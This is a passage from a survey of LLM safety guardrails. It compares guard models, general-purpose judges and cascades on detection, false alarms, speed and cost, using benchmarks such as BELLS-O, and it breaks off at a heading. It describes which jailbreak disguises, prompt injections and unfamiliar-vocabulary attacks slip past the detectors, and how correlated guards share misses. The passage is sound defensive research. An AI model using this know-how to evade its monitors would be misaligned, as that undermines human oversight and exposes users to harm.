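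*A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails* (Islam, Alam and Surdeanu, 2026) presents ARBITER, a guard designed to get the benefit of reasoning from very little text. It has eight billion parameters and judges only prompts. It first writes the best case that the prompt is harmless, then the best case that it is harmful, in up to 24 tokens each. It then compares the two in up to 40 tokens and gives a verdict, along with the words in the prompt that make it unsafe. For a question about how to kill a process, the harmless case would be that the user wants to close a computer program.

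Islam and colleagues trained ARBITER on reasoning written by its own base model, Llama 3.1, so they did not need a larger model as a teacher. Ordinary fine-tuning gives every token equal weight, so a one-word verdict has little influence compared with 88 tokens of reasoning. The researchers therefore averaged the errors separately for the reasoning, the verdict and the other parts of the output, then gave the verdict ten times the weight of the reasoning.

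After ordinary fine-tuning on the AEGIS2.0 dataset, the guard had an F1 of 83.9% without reasoning and 77.8% with it. The new training method raised the score with reasoning to 87.1%. However, the researchers did not try the new method on a guard without reasoning, so some or all of the improvement over 83.9% may come from the training method rather than from reasoning.

ARBITER's written reasoning also doesn't always match its final verdict. Two people read 200 examples and found that the comparison of the two cases agreed with the verdict in about 85% of them.

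### Keeping the reasoning but not the text

The same team's next guard, LR-Guard, replaces written reasoning with 32 special tokens added to the end of each prompt (Islam, Alam and Surdeanu, 2026, *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction*). Eight are for the harmless case, eight for the harmful case and 16 for the comparison, and none has a meaning in ordinary language. The researchers trained the guard so that its internal representations at these positions resembled ARBITER's at the matching stages of its reasoning. A model can read 32 tokens in a single pass, which is much faster than writing 88 one after another.

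Both guards come in three versions, each trained on one dataset (AEGIS2.0, WildGuardMix or ToxicChat) and tested on all three. The table gives average F1 separately for tests on the training dataset and tests on the other two. The times are per prompt on one graphics card.

| Guard | Same dataset | Other datasets | One prompt at a time | Batches of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reasoning, ordinary training | 84.4% | 75.3% | – | – |
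| ARBITER | 86.2% | 76.4% | 9.82 s | 0.66 s |
| LR-Guard | 86.9% | 76.3% | 0.51 s | 0.06 s |

LR-Guard is about as accurate as ARBITER and 19 times as fast on single prompts. Without the list of suspicious words, it can give a verdict in 0.07 seconds. But on average, each guard outperforms one without reasoning by only one to three points.

ARBITER takes about 33 seconds to process a batch of 50 prompts, or about 0.66 seconds per prompt, but each user may have to wait for the whole batch. The first paper gives ARBITER's time as 0.664 seconds, against 0.067 for a guard without reasoning. The ARBITER figure matches the later measurement for batches of 50, so it reflects how quickly the guard gets through many prompts, not how long one user waits.

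ARBITER's 9.82 seconds may also overstate how much delay reasoning adds. LR-Guard can write out its reasoning for all three stages when asked, and this adds only about 2.3 seconds. ARBITER writes similar text, so much of its delay may come from the way the researchers ran it. Shorter reasoning also adds less delay. Islam and colleagues cite an earlier study in which unrestricted reasoning increased a guard's delay by 171%, and reasoning limited to one sentence increased it by 35%.

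The text that LR-Guard reconstructs is weak evidence of how it reached a verdict, because the researchers trained the guard to reproduce ARBITER's reasoning. There is stronger evidence that the special tokens affect the decision. When the researchers replaced the internal activations at those tokens with activations from a prompt that had the opposite label, the guard generally became less confident in the correct answer.

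### Guards that take the operator's own policy

Reasoning may be more useful when the rules are new to the guard. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) presents two free models, with roughly 20 and 120 billion parameters, that can judge a user's message, a response or a whole conversation against a policy supplied with the text. The policy need not concern safety. For example, a gaming forum could use one of the models to find posts about cheating. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-safeguard technical report* (2025), the models read only text, and operators can choose low, medium or high reasoning effort.

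OpenAI tested the models by giving them several policies at once and counting an answer as correct only if it was right under every policy. Maginative's *OpenAI Releases Open-Weight Safety Models That Rewrite Policy Rules on the Fly* reports that the larger model got 46.3% of the texts right and GPT-5 got 43.2%. These figures are low partly because the scoring is strict. A guard that was right 86% of the time on each of five policies, with independent mistakes, would get only 47% of the texts entirely right. Even so, the test shows that an operator with several policies should expect a guard to often get at least one of them wrong.

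OpenAI acknowledges that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still be more accurate than gpt-oss-safeguard. It recommends the models mainly for new or fast-changing harms, subtle cases, and operators who lack enough examples to train a classifier. The models are also slow and take a lot of computing power to run on all content. OpenAI sometimes runs a similar internal tool only on content that a smaller classifier has selected. In some launches, this kind of safety reasoning still took up to 16% of the total computing power.

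A guard of this type also depends on how well the operator writes the policy. OpenAI's *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026) notes that even experienced teams struggle to turn general aims into precise rules. In March 2026 the company released ready-made policies for the two existing models instead of new versions. The policies cover six risks to teenagers, including dangerous challenges, harmful body ideals and romantic or violent role-play. Developers can edit the policies and use them with other reasoning models.

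## Text safeguards compared on detection, false alarms, speed and cost

The best guard models now catch about as many plainly harmful prompts as the best general-purpose judges, and they answer faster. General-purpose judges are better at telling a disguised harmful request from a harmless one, while two narrow detectors are better at catching prompt injection. These results come mainly from BELLS-O, the June 2026 test of 33 safeguards by Waibl and colleagues, which revised a simpler conclusion from the year before.

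### The 2025 result

Mariaccia, Segerie and Dorn (2025), in *The Bitter Lesson of Misuse Detection*, compared six general-purpose models with five safeguard products. They told each general model to output 1 for a harmful prompt and 0 for a benign one, with no list of harms. They then combined three measurements:

score = ¼ × *d*₁ + ¼ × *d*₂ + ½ × (1 − *f*)

where *d*₁ is the detection rate on plain harmful requests, *d*₂ is the rate on the same kind of request in jailbreak form, and *f* is the false-positive rate. A tool that flagged everything would score 0.5, and so would one that flagged nothing. GPT-4 scored 0.926. The best products were NVIDIA's NeMo (0.820) and Lakera Guard (0.810), and the first Prompt Guard scored 0.646. All six general models beat all five products, though the weakest of them beat NeMo by only 0.005.

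The study provides little evidence about guard models, however. Most of the five products were designed to detect jailbreaks, not plain requests. LLM Guard caught 79.9% of the jailbreaks and 0.2% of the plain requests. The paper's main table seems to have these two columns swapped, judging by its breakdown by category, but this doesn't affect the score, which weights them equally. The best "specialised" product, NeMo, used GPT-3.5 with a detailed prompt as its judge, so it relied on an older general-purpose model. The only guard model was Llama Guard 4, which the researchers tested only on plain requests. It caught about 63% of them, fewer than any of the general models.

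Mariaccia and colleagues also found that models often answer prompts they would classify as harmful. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so for up to 30% of such prompts and Mistral Large for more than half. A separate check can therefore help even if the same model performs it.

### How BELLS-O works

| Test | Harmful items | Harmless items | Tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts | 1,100 | 300 | 24 |
| Responses | 1,000 | 300 | 23 |
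| Jailbreaks (four datasets) | 17,104 | 1,945 | 19 |
| Prompt injection (two datasets) | 462 | 1,766 | 19 |

The harmful prompts cover 11 categories, with 100 prompts in each: weapons of mass destruction, cyber attacks, harm to minors, manipulation (including fraud), hate speech, illegal activities, dishonesty (such as plagiarism and spam), physical harm, privacy, self-harm and sexual content. In most categories, the researchers wrote 30 prompts, took 40 from earlier datasets and generated 30 with an uncensored Mistral model. Two of the researchers approved every prompt.

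A small Mistral model initially caught about 97% of the harmful machine-written prompts, far more than any other tool, perhaps because it recognised the style of a related model. When Waibl and colleagues had a different model reword the prompts, its score fell to 94%, while the other tools' scores barely moved.

BELLS-O reports detection rate, false-positive rate, time and cost separately. A combined score has to set how much each measure counts against the others. In the 2025 score, one percentage point of false alarms cancels out one point on both detection rates. That weighting may suit a bank but not a children's website. With separate measures, an operator can rule out any tool that is worse than another on all four and choose among the rest, known as the Pareto frontier.

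BELLS-O also tests most specialised tools only on the job they were built for, which corrects the main unfairness of the 2025 study. It runs Lakera Guard, which is built for both jobs, on all the tests.

### Plainly harmful prompts and responses

The table shows a selection of tools. "General" marks a general-purpose judge, and the costs are for checking prompts one at a time.

| Tool | Harmful prompts caught | Harmless prompts flagged | Harmful responses caught | Harmless responses flagged | Seconds per prompt | Cost per 1,000 prompts |
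|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 94.9% | 0.0% | 95.8% | 0.0% | 0.19 | $0.13 |
| gpt-oss-120b (general) | 93.5% | 0.3% | 94.6% | 0.2% | 0.72 | $0.06 |
| Granite Guardian 3.3 | 93.1% | 0.3% | 91.3% | 0.0% | 0.19 | $0.13 |
| Ministral 3B (general) | 92.9% | 1.7% | 96.1% | 6.9% | 0.43 | $0.03 |
| Lakera Guard | 89.6% | 20.3% | 93.9% | 14.0% | 0.21 | Free tier |
| GPT-5.2 (general) | 89.5% | 0.3% | 95.4% | 0.0% | 1.04 | $0.49 |
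| OpenAI's moderation service | 74.1% | 2.3% | 69.9% | 0.7% | 0.34 | Free |
| Llama Guard 4 | 70.4% | 2.0% | 82.3% | 2.7% | 0.29 | $0.05 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 (general) | 64.6% | 0.0% | 92.1% | 0.0% | 0.68 | $0.11 |
| ShieldGemma-2B | 18.3% | 0.0% | 18.0% | 0.0% | 0.03 | $0.02 |

The guard models include both the best and the worst tool in the test, so which guard is used matters more than whether the tool is a guard or a general-purpose judge. Settings matter too, since Qwen3Guard caught 94.9% in strict mode but would have caught only 82.3% in loose mode.

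Qwen3Guard's lead over gpt-oss-120b may be due to chance. It caught 40 harmful prompts that gpt-oss-120b missed, and missed 23 that gpt-oss-120b caught. A split that uneven would arise by chance about 4% of the time, which is weak evidence given that the researchers compared ten pairs of tools. On responses, none of the differences among the top five tools was statistically significant.

Its false-positive rate of 0.0% is based on only 300 harmless prompts, and Waibl and colleagues calculate that the true rate could be as high as 1.3%. If one prompt in 1,000 were harmful, only about 7% of the guard's alarms would be correct at that rate, compared with all of them if the true rate were zero. The harmless prompts were also unambiguous everyday requests, so every tool would probably raise more false alarms on borderline ones.

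The general models' results depend on the instruction. Each model received one short question asking whether the text was harmful. In separate trials, a longer instruction raised Claude Sonnet 4.6's accuracy from 74.5% to 84.5% but lowered GPT-5.2's from 93.9% to 86.1%. Adding the benchmark's own list of categories brought GPT-5.2 back only to 89.8%. Operators using a general-purpose judge should therefore try several instructions on their chosen model.

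Claude Haiku 4.5 caught far more harmful responses than harmful prompts, perhaps because it may accept a worrying question if a safe answer is possible. The responses were also extreme, because the researchers had told an uncensored model to be as harmful as it could. Ordinary chatbots' mistakes are likely to be harder to spot. The researchers read only 200 of the 1,000 responses.

### What speed and cost depend on

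The median guard was about five times as fast as the median general-purpose judge, but this comparison favours the guards. Waibl and colleagues ran many of the guards on their own graphics card, whereas the times for all the general-purpose judges included network delay. Among tools reached over the internet, the guards were about three times as fast.

Cost depends mostly on traffic, because checking prompts one at a time leaves a graphics card mostly idle. In testing, sending 512 prompts at once to a cheaper card cut Qwen3Guard-8B's cost from 13 cents per 1,000 prompts to less than half a cent, though each prompt has to wait for its batch.

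The guard saves money only if it has enough prompts to check. Renting the cheaper card cost $1.50 an hour, or $36 a day, which would buy checks of about 560,000 short prompts from gpt-oss-120b or 73,000 from GPT-5.2. A company that checks fewer prompts a day than this would spend less by paying for each check than by renting a card around the clock.

A hosted service can also change without notice. GPT-5.2's detection rate for harmful prompts was 4.3 percentage points lower than in a run about six months earlier under the same model name, and the researchers could not identify why. Lakera Guard's false-positive rate on prompts rose from 16.0% to 20.3%.

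### Jailbreaks

The rates in the next table are averages over several datasets. The difference column subtracts the false-positive rate from the detection rate. A tool that reacted only to the form of a jailbreak would flag harmful and harmless requests equally often, so its difference would be zero.

| Tool | Harmful jailbreaks caught | Harmless requests in jailbreak form flagged | Difference | Seconds per prompt |
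|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lakera Guard | 95.3% | 81.9% | 13 points | 0.21 |
| GPT-5.2 (general) | 90.5% | 15.9% | 75 points | 1.25 |
| gpt-oss-120b (general) | 88.2% | 14.7% | 74 points | 2.46 |
| GPT-5.4 (general) | 86.4% | 12.5% | 74 points | 0.94 |
| GPT-5-mini (general) | 81.5% | 7.6% | 74 points | 0.95 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 (general) | 77.7% | 14.4% | 63 points | 2.03 |
| PIGuard | 72.7% | 58.5% | 14 points | 0.21 |
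| Prompt Guard 2 (86M) | 52% | 31% | 21 points | 0.03 |

Lakera Guard's high detection rate is weak evidence that it recognises harm, because it also flagged most of the harmless requests. But the labelling puts it at a disadvantage, because Waibl and colleagues labelled harmless questions in jailbreak form as harmless, while Lakera Guard and PIGuard look for the form. The researchers left such prompts out of the 2025 score because they considered them ambiguous. An operator who wants to stop every jailbreak attempt would consider most of Lakera Guard's "false alarms" correct, and would say GPT-5.2 missed 84% of those attempts.

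Prompt Guard 2 would miss many attacks with or without relabelling, because it flagged only about half of the harmful jailbreaks and a third of the harmless ones. The labelling also doesn't explain all of Lakera Guard's false alarms, since the tool flagged a fifth of the everyday prompts in the earlier test, which had nothing to do with jailbreaks.

The jailbreak figures are less certain than the large number of prompts suggests, because the researchers made 8,233 of the attacks by rewriting ten requests. They estimate that this repetition inflates the statistical uncertainty about 53-fold, so these attacks provide about as much evidence as 155 independent ones. All 836 harmless prompts in the same dataset are versions of a single sentence. The researchers also ran the jailbreak tests only once, whereas they repeated the prompt and response tests five times with nearly identical results.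 A second run might change the order of the OpenAI models, but it is very unlikely to close a gap of 50 points or more in the difference column.

The rates leave out unclear answers and written refusals, since neither gives a verdict. Together these made up a quarter of gpt-oss-20b's replies in the jailbreak and injection tests. Anthropic's own classifiers sometimes stopped requests to Claude models, and the researchers counted those requests as flagged. These cases caused most of Claude Sonnet 4.6's false alarms. Without them, its false-positive rate would be 3.5% instead of 14.4%.

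BELLS-O does not include attacks that build up over several turns of conversation or attacks on agents that use tools, so its results should not be applied to either.

### Prompt injection

Narrow detectors did much better than general-purpose judges on prompt injection. PIGuard caught 92.1% of injections and flagged 0.3% of harmless texts. Lakera Guard caught 95.6% but flagged 14.4% of harmless texts. The best general-purpose judge, gpt-oss-120b, caught 69.2% of injections.

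Nearly all of this gap comes from one of the two datasets:

| Tool | Caught in deepset's dataset | Caught in the "Malignant" dataset |
|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | 85.2% | 99.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b (general) | 44.5% | 93.9% |
| GPT-5.2 (general) | 36.5% | 96.0% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (86M) | 22.8% | 93.5% |

Many injections in the dataset from the software company deepset are requests for something harmless. Waibl and colleagues asked the general models whether the text was harmful, so a model could correctly answer "no" and still be marked wrong. They acknowledge that asking about injection instead might narrow the gap. Liu's tests on agent data suggest that this would not always be enough, because two small general models still missed many attacks even when they could see the user's request.

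PIGuard's result may not carry over to other kinds of text either, since it missed nearly all of the AgentDojo attacks in Liu's tests.

### Why newer models raise fewer false alarms

In the jailbreak tests, newer or larger general models usually did not catch more attacks than older or smaller ones. The table gives changes in percentage points.

| Newer or larger model | Compared with | Attacks caught | Harmless requests flagged |
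|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | +2.0 | −11.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.2 | −4.1 | −3.4 |
| GPT-5-mini | GPT-5-nano | −7.0 | −10.5 |
| Ministral 14B | Ministral 3B | −6.3 | −19.6 |
| Mistral Large 3 | Ministral 14B | 0.0 | −3.6 |
| gpt-oss-120b | gpt-oss-20b | +18.5 | +3.6 |

A judge can raise fewer false alarms by using a higher threshold for flagging, which also lowers detection, or by getting better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. GPT-5.4's detection and false-alarm rates fell by similar amounts, so it looks like GPT-5.2 with a higher threshold. Ministral 14B's false-alarm rate fell three times as much as its detection rate, which suggests that it is better at telling the two kinds of request apart.

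Waibl and colleagues did not test the cause, but their data suggest why better understanding reduces false alarms more than it improves attack detection. A capable model can recognise that an alarming story contains only a request for a recipe. Attack detection has less room to improve because general models already catch about nine in ten attacks of most types. Many of the remaining misses come from one type of disguise, which the median general model catches only 10% of the time. In their own jailbreak dataset, this type accounts for almost two thirds of GPT-5.2's misses. Two narrow detectors catch it reliably, but they also flag most harmless text in the same form.

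The large gain for gpt-oss-120b is partly due to how refusals were handled. The smaller gpt-oss-20b often refused to answer, mostly on harmful prompts, and the main results exclude those replies. Counting each refusal as a block shrinks the gain from 18.5 to 11.1 points.

The better choice within a pair depends on what each mistake costs. Suppose that a stricter judge has a detection rate higher by Δ*d* and a false-positive rate higher by Δ*f*, and that a share *p* of the prompts are attacks. Ignoring running costs, the stricter judge is worth using if

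cost of a missed attack / cost of a false alarm > ((1 − *p*) × Δ*f*) / (*p* × Δ*d*)

GPT-5.2's detection rate is 4.1 points higher than GPT-5.4's (Δ*d*), but its false-alarm rate is also 3.4 points higher (Δ*f*). If 1% of jailbreak-like prompts are truly harmful, GPT-5.2 is the better choice only if a missed attack is at least 82 times as bad as a false alarm. If 20% are harmful, that threshold falls to about three times.

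### Blind spots by category

A good overall detection rate can hide a weak category. Averaged over all 24 tools, detection of harmful prompts was lowest for dishonesty (66%), hate speech (73%) and manipulation (74%), and highest for harm to minors and weapons of mass destruction (both about 91%). Individual tools had much larger gaps:

| Tool | All harmful prompts | Weakest category | Caught in that category |
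|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's Azure text service | 52.9% | Cyber attacks | 7.0% |
| OpenAI's moderation service | 74.1% | Manipulation | 38.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 (general) | 64.6% | Self-harm | 38.2% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 70.4% | Hate speech | 42.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 (general) | 74.0% | Privacy | 48.6% |
| GPT-5.2 (general) | 89.5% | Hate speech | 64.4% |
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 94.9% | Hate speech | 85.0% |

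Each category has only about 100 prompts, so a rate could easily be off by nine points, and the Azure result comes from a single run. Even so, Azure clearly did better in some categories than in others. It caught at least 88% of prompts about hate, sexual content, self-harm and harm to minors, but no more than 29% in five other categories. A guard designed to cover only some of these categories would produce the same pattern even if it worked perfectly.

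General models have no taxonomy, so their gaps need a different explanation. GPT-5.2 caught 66.6% of the self-harm prompts but 95.2% of the self-harm responses. It may classify a message from a person in distress as a request for help rather than a harmful request. An operator who wants to send such users to a crisis line would need to put that in the judge's instructions.

### Rules for particular industries

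BELLS-O's categories are broader than many companies' rules. *POLY-GUARD* (Kang, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark separate from the PolyGuard guard models, draws over 1,000 rules from more than 150 policy documents in eight fields. An uncensored model wrote examples that broke each rule, and the researchers then had these turned into harmless examples on the same topic. They tested 19 guards. The table shows F1 scores, multiplied by 100.

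| Guard | Private messaging | Human resources | Finance | Law | Code | Cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian (3B) | 71.1 | 80.1 | 90.4 | 80.2 | 63.8 | 85.0 |
| LLM Guard using GPT-4o | 76.8 | 71.2 | 85.9 | 71.0 | 49.0 | 83.9 |
| Llama Guard 2 | 49.7 | 52.5 | 64.6 | 62.2 | 51.0 | 88.0 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 62.1 | 36.3 | 58.5 | 56.6 | 39.0 | 83.5 |
| Azure Content Safety | 20.2 | 4.4 | 0.0 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 3.3 |

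These scores are easy to misread as accuracy. If half of the examples are harmless, as the way they were made suggests, a guard that flagged everything would score 66.7. Llama Guard 2 scored lower than that in five of the six columns.

The published results also give each guard's detection rate *R*, which makes it possible to work out its precision:

precision = (F1 × *R*) / (2*R* − F1)

Granite Guardian detected 86.0% of harmful examples in finance and 81.6% in private messaging, but its precision was about 95% in finance and only 63% in messaging. With equal numbers of harmful and harmless examples, it would have wrongly flagged about 4% of the harmless ones in finance and 48% in messaging. Kang and colleagues conclude that guards often err toward missing harm rather than raising false alarms, but Granite Guardian clearly does the opposite on social media.

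A newer version of a guard is not always better for a given industry. Llama Guard 4 did better than Llama Guard 2 in messaging but worse in the other five columns. On examples based on the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, Llama Guard 2 scored 64.4 and Llama Guard 4 scored 6.0. A low score may reflect what a guard was designed to cover rather than a fault. Azure's taxonomy, for example, may not include breaches of workplace or financial rules at all. A bank that relied on Azure to enforce such rules would still have almost no protection.

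### Text results from SingGuard's developers

In Ant Group's tests, published in *SingGuard*, guards and general models also scored similarly on prompts. The table gives average F1 over nine prompt sets and eight response sets.

| Model | Prompts | Responses |
|---|---|---|
| SingGuard-8B | 0.874 | 0.877 |
| YuFeng-XGuard (a guard that can explain its verdicts) | 0.867 | 0.851 |
| GPT-5.1 (general) | 0.860 | 0.780 |
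| Qwen3Guard-8B, strict | 0.849 | 0.860 |
| Gemini 3 Pro (general) | 0.804 | 0.743 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.770 | 0.770 |

SingGuard's lead on prompts is tiny. Without Ant Group's internal dataset, one of the nine used, SingGuard-8B leads YuFeng-XGuard by only 0.001. The team also trained SingGuard on the training portions of some of the other datasets.

The gap on responses is larger, and it conflicts with the results of BELLS-O, where GPT-5.2 did as well as Qwen3Guard. False alarms may explain the difference. On one multilingual set of responses, 38% of GPT-5.1's alarms and 52% of Gemini 3 Pro's were wrong, compared with 24% of Qwen3Guard's. A judge might flag a polite refusal because the question before it was harmful. BELLS-O would not reveal this mistake because its harmless responses all answer harmless questions.

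Language also matters. On the multilingual RTP-LX prompts, GPT-5.1 caught 45% and Qwen3Guard in strict mode caught 83%.

### Three deployments

A homework chatbot that receives a million prompts a day, mostly plain questions in several languages, would do best with Qwen3Guard-8B in strict mode, checking both prompts and responses. One graphics card, rented for $36 a day, could handle the prompts if they arrived steadily, while GPT-5.2 would cost about $490 a day and catch no more. The operator should test the guard on requests to cheat, because dishonesty was one of its weaker categories, at 88%.

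On a fiction-writing service, users constantly write villains who give orders, so harmless prompts often look like jailbreaks. A general-purpose judge, probably GPT-5-mini, is the best fit for such a service in these tests. On jailbreak-style prompts that use role-play and similar scenarios, GPT-5-mini caught 92% of the harmful ones and flagged 7 of 100 harmless ones. GPT-5.2 caught 95% but flagged 19, and Lakera Guard caught 99% but flagged 94. GPT-5-mini adds about a second of delay and costs about 11 cents per 1,000 prompts.

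PIGuard is the best choice in BELLS-O for a shop's support chatbot that reads only short customer messages, if the owner mainly wants to stop people from overriding its instructions. It takes about 0.03 seconds on short texts and rarely raised a false alarm in the injection tests. Horizon-Labs would be a better choice if the shop later lets the chatbot read emails and order records, because it did best in Liu's agent tests.

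## Combining several safeguards

If one guard is not enough, an operator can run two. Suppose guard A detects 90% of attacks, guard B detects 80%, and each wrongly flags 1% of harmless prompts. How well the pair works depends on the rule for combining their verdicts and on how often both guards make the same mistake.

### Blocking when either guard fires, or only when both do

Suppose guard A catches 90% of attacks, guard B catches 80%, and each wrongly blocks 1% of harmless prompts. If their errors are independent, 2% of attacks (0.1 × 0.2) get past both, so blocking a prompt when either guard flags it catches 98%. The false-positive rate nearly doubles, to 1.99% (1 − 0.99 × 0.99). Blocking only when both guards flag a prompt catches 72% of attacks (0.9 × 0.8) and wrongly blocks 0.01% of harmless prompts.

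If 1,000 of a million prompts are attacks, the "either" rule catches 980 of them and raises about 19,900 false alarms. The "both" rule catches 720 and raises about 100 false alarms.

Real guards' errors are rarely independent. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give the general formula. If *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the two miss rates and *ρ* is the correlation between the guards' misses, then

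share of attacks that both miss = *m*₁*m*₂ + *ρ* × √(*m*₁(1 − *m*₁) × *m*₂(1 − *m*₂))

The same formula works for false alarms. The table applies it to guards A and B, using the same correlation for both kinds of error.

| Correlation | "Either" rule: attacks caught | "Either" rule: false positives | "Both" rule: attacks caught | "Both" rule: false positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 98% | 1.99% | 72% | 0.01% |
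| 0.2 | 96% | 1.8% | 74% | 0.2% |
| 0.5 | 92% | 1.5% | 78% | 0.5% |

At a correlation of 0.5, guard B adds only two percentage points to A's detection rate. At 0.67 it adds nothing, because B then misses every attack that A misses. The "both" rule loses even more of its advantage. At a correlation of 0.5, its false alarms rise from about 100 per million prompts to about 5,000, because when one guard wrongly flags a harmless prompt, the other now often does too.

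### Why guards make the same mistakes

Many developers build guard models by fine-tuning the same few open models on the same public datasets. If those datasets lack a certain kind of attack, none of the guards will have been trained on it, so buying from two vendors may not help much. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), which is about AI models that write and test software, calls vendor names weak evidence of independence for similar reasons. It cites a study in which combining different models gave less than half the improvement in reliability that independent errors would have given.

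Alotaibi and Ahmed tested seven safeguards around Vicuna-7B, an old and weakly protected chatbot. Even with no safeguards, two runs of the same attack tended to succeed on the same harmful requests, with a correlation of 0.62. No pair of safeguards had a clearly higher correlation than that. Much of the overlap may come from the chatbot, which answers some harmful requests more readily than others, rather than from similarities between the safeguards. The correlations measure whether attacks succeeded on the same requests, but each safeguard faced a new attack prompt, so these figures can't be used directly in the formula above.

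The number of safeguards mattered little in this test. One guard model cut the attack's success rate from 74% to 3%, another safeguard cut it only to 65%, and the other five had no measurable effect. The same guard model let through 19% of attacks of a different kind. The full stack refused 83% of the harmless test prompts, compared with the 60% predicted from separate measurements of each safeguard. These prompts resembled harmful ones, so the refusal rate on ordinary traffic would be much lower. But the gap between 60% and 83% shows that an operator should measure the error rate of the whole stack rather than calculate it from the parts.

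Guards that work in different ways share fewer errors. *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?* (Majhi, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) compared a classifier based on word frequencies with a small neural network. Only 23% of their errors overlapped, even though both were trained on the same data. Guards with different jobs, such as a prompt-injection detector and a guard model for harmful content, also combine well.

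### Cascades

Running every guard on every prompt is expensive, and even parallel checks take as long as the slowest one. In a cascade, a fast check examines everything and passes only doubtful cases to a slower one. The average delay is

average delay = fast check's time + *p* × slow check's time

where *p* is the share of cases passed on. In BELLS-O, the fastest narrow detectors took about 0.03 seconds and GPT-5.2 about one second. If the detector passes on 5% of prompts, the average delay is 0.03 + 0.05 × 1 = 0.08 seconds. This is an average of two very different experiences, because 95% of users wait 0.03 seconds and the rest wait 1.03.

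Some developers now design guards for this arrangement. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) describes a 0.8-billion-parameter guard that can screen every request and a 4-billion-parameter version that can judge borderline cases. SingGuard's hybrid mode does something similar within one model.

A cascade mainly saves time and money, and it can be less accurate than its better component. *CT0* (2026), a study of models for cybersecurity work, reports three tasks on which the cascade scored between 2 and 14 points below the better of its two methods. The slow check can't correct mistakes that never reach it, so if the fast check confidently passes 10% of attacks, the cascade will miss at least 10%.

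Majhi and colleagues' cascade combines a pattern filter, a word-frequency classifier and a small neural network. On familiar kinds of prompt, the word-frequency classifier settled 80% of cases with little loss of accuracy. On attacks from sources outside its training data, it made wrong decisions with high confidence. Such a classifier gives almost no weight to words it has not seen in training, so it rates an attack in new vocabulary as harmless. Majhi and colleagues report that 72% of these attacks never reached the neural network. If all of those passed, the cascade caught at most 28%, yet its F1 of 0.573 implies that it caught about 40%. The two figures may come from different versions, but under either one, most of the unfamiliar attacks got through.

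The remedy is to have the fast check flag content more readily. A false alarm at this stage causes a short wait instead of a refusal, so the operator can set a much lower flagging threshold than for a guard that blocks content by itself.

### KidsNanny, a cascade for images

Panchal and colleagues built KidsNanny to protect children from unsafe pictures. Its visual stage, an image classifier and an object detector, checks every picture in 11.7 milliseconds. If the picture looks unsafe or doubtful, or contains writing, the text stage extracts the words and sends them, with the names of the detected objects, to a language model with seven billion parameters. The language model never receives the picture, which keeps the total time to 120 milliseconds but means the model can't correct the visual stage by examining the picture.

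The researchers compared the visual stage with detectors that use only pixels, and the full system with guards that can also process language. All of them classified the 1,054 pictures in UnsafeBench's sexual category. The false-positive rates below are calculated from the published precision and detection rates.

| Tool | Type | Unsafe images caught | Harmless images flagged | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
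| Falconsai | Vision only | 41% | 7% | 7 ms |
| AdamCodd | Vision only | 68% | 29% | 7 ms |
| Freepik | Vision only | 76% | 21% | 16 ms |
| NudeNet | Vision only | 78% | 51% | 35 ms |
| KidsNanny, visual stage | Vision only | 89% | 36% | 12 ms |
| LlavaGuard | Multimodal | 83% | 25% | 4,138 ms |
| ShieldGemma 2 | Multimodal | 94% | 93% | 1,136 ms |
| KidsNanny, both stages | Multimodal | 89% | 33% | 120 ms |

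The text stage made little difference overall, catching two more unsafe pictures and removing ten of 133 false alarms. It mattered more for the 44 pictures whose safety depended mainly on their words. KidsNanny caught all 25 unsafe pictures in that group, while LlavaGuard caught 14, but KidsNanny also flagged eight of the 19 harmless ones. On the full set, KidsNanny caught more unsafe pictures than LlavaGuard but raised more false alarms, so its clearest advantage is speed.

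If only 5% of a website's pictures needed the text stage, the average time would be about 17 milliseconds. In this test, at least 70% needed it, because the visual stage flagged that many.

Panchal and colleagues work for Vartit Technology, the company that owns KidsNanny. They acknowledge the conflict of interest and call for independent testing. They also keep the exact models and training data secret, so nobody else can rebuild the system to check the results.

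### Checking the prompt, then the response

*GuardrailAgent* (Chang, Chu and colleagues, November 2026) describes a system that uses language models to check both a chatbot's prompts and its responses. One agent compares each prompt with a collection of known jailbreaks and with summaries of published attack strategies. If the prompt passes, another agent compares the chatbot's response with example responses to successful jailbreaks.

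GuardrailAgent wrongly flagged 1.6% of 1,000 harmless prompts, compared with 0.1% for Llama Guard 4 and 2.2% for OpenAI's moderation service. The researchers tested how much the response check adds by using only jailbreaks that had produced unsafe answers from the target chatbot.

| Tool | Missed at the prompt | Share of those caught at the response | Caught overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GuardrailAgent | 13.7% | 15.9% | 88.5% |
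| Llama Guard 4 | 40.8% | 13.7% | 64.8% |
| OpenAI's moderation service | 56.2% | 3.1% | 45.5% |

For all three tools, when a prompt got past the prompt check, the response usually got past the response check too. GuardrailAgent's response check therefore raised detection only from 86.3% to 88.5%. The tests targeted ChatGLM3-6B, an older chatbot with weak protections, so the results may differ for current models.

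When the response check catches an attack that the prompt check missed, the system can also add that prompt to its collection. Starting with an empty collection and no outside material, GuardrailAgent raised its detection rate at the prompt from 3.3% to 80% after about 90 attacks. It learned fastest from attacks that reuse a template and struggled more with those that vary their wording. The system can learn only from misses that the response check catches, and in the test above it caught fewer than one in six. A false alarm on a response could also lead the system to block similar harmless prompts.

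The system takes 6.8 seconds to check the prompt and 3.6 seconds to check the response. It can stop early when it detects an attack, but a harmless conversation has to go through both checks. Ordinary users would therefore wait longest, about 10 seconds, and each of their requests would cost the operator almost a cent.

### Classifiers that providers build around their own models

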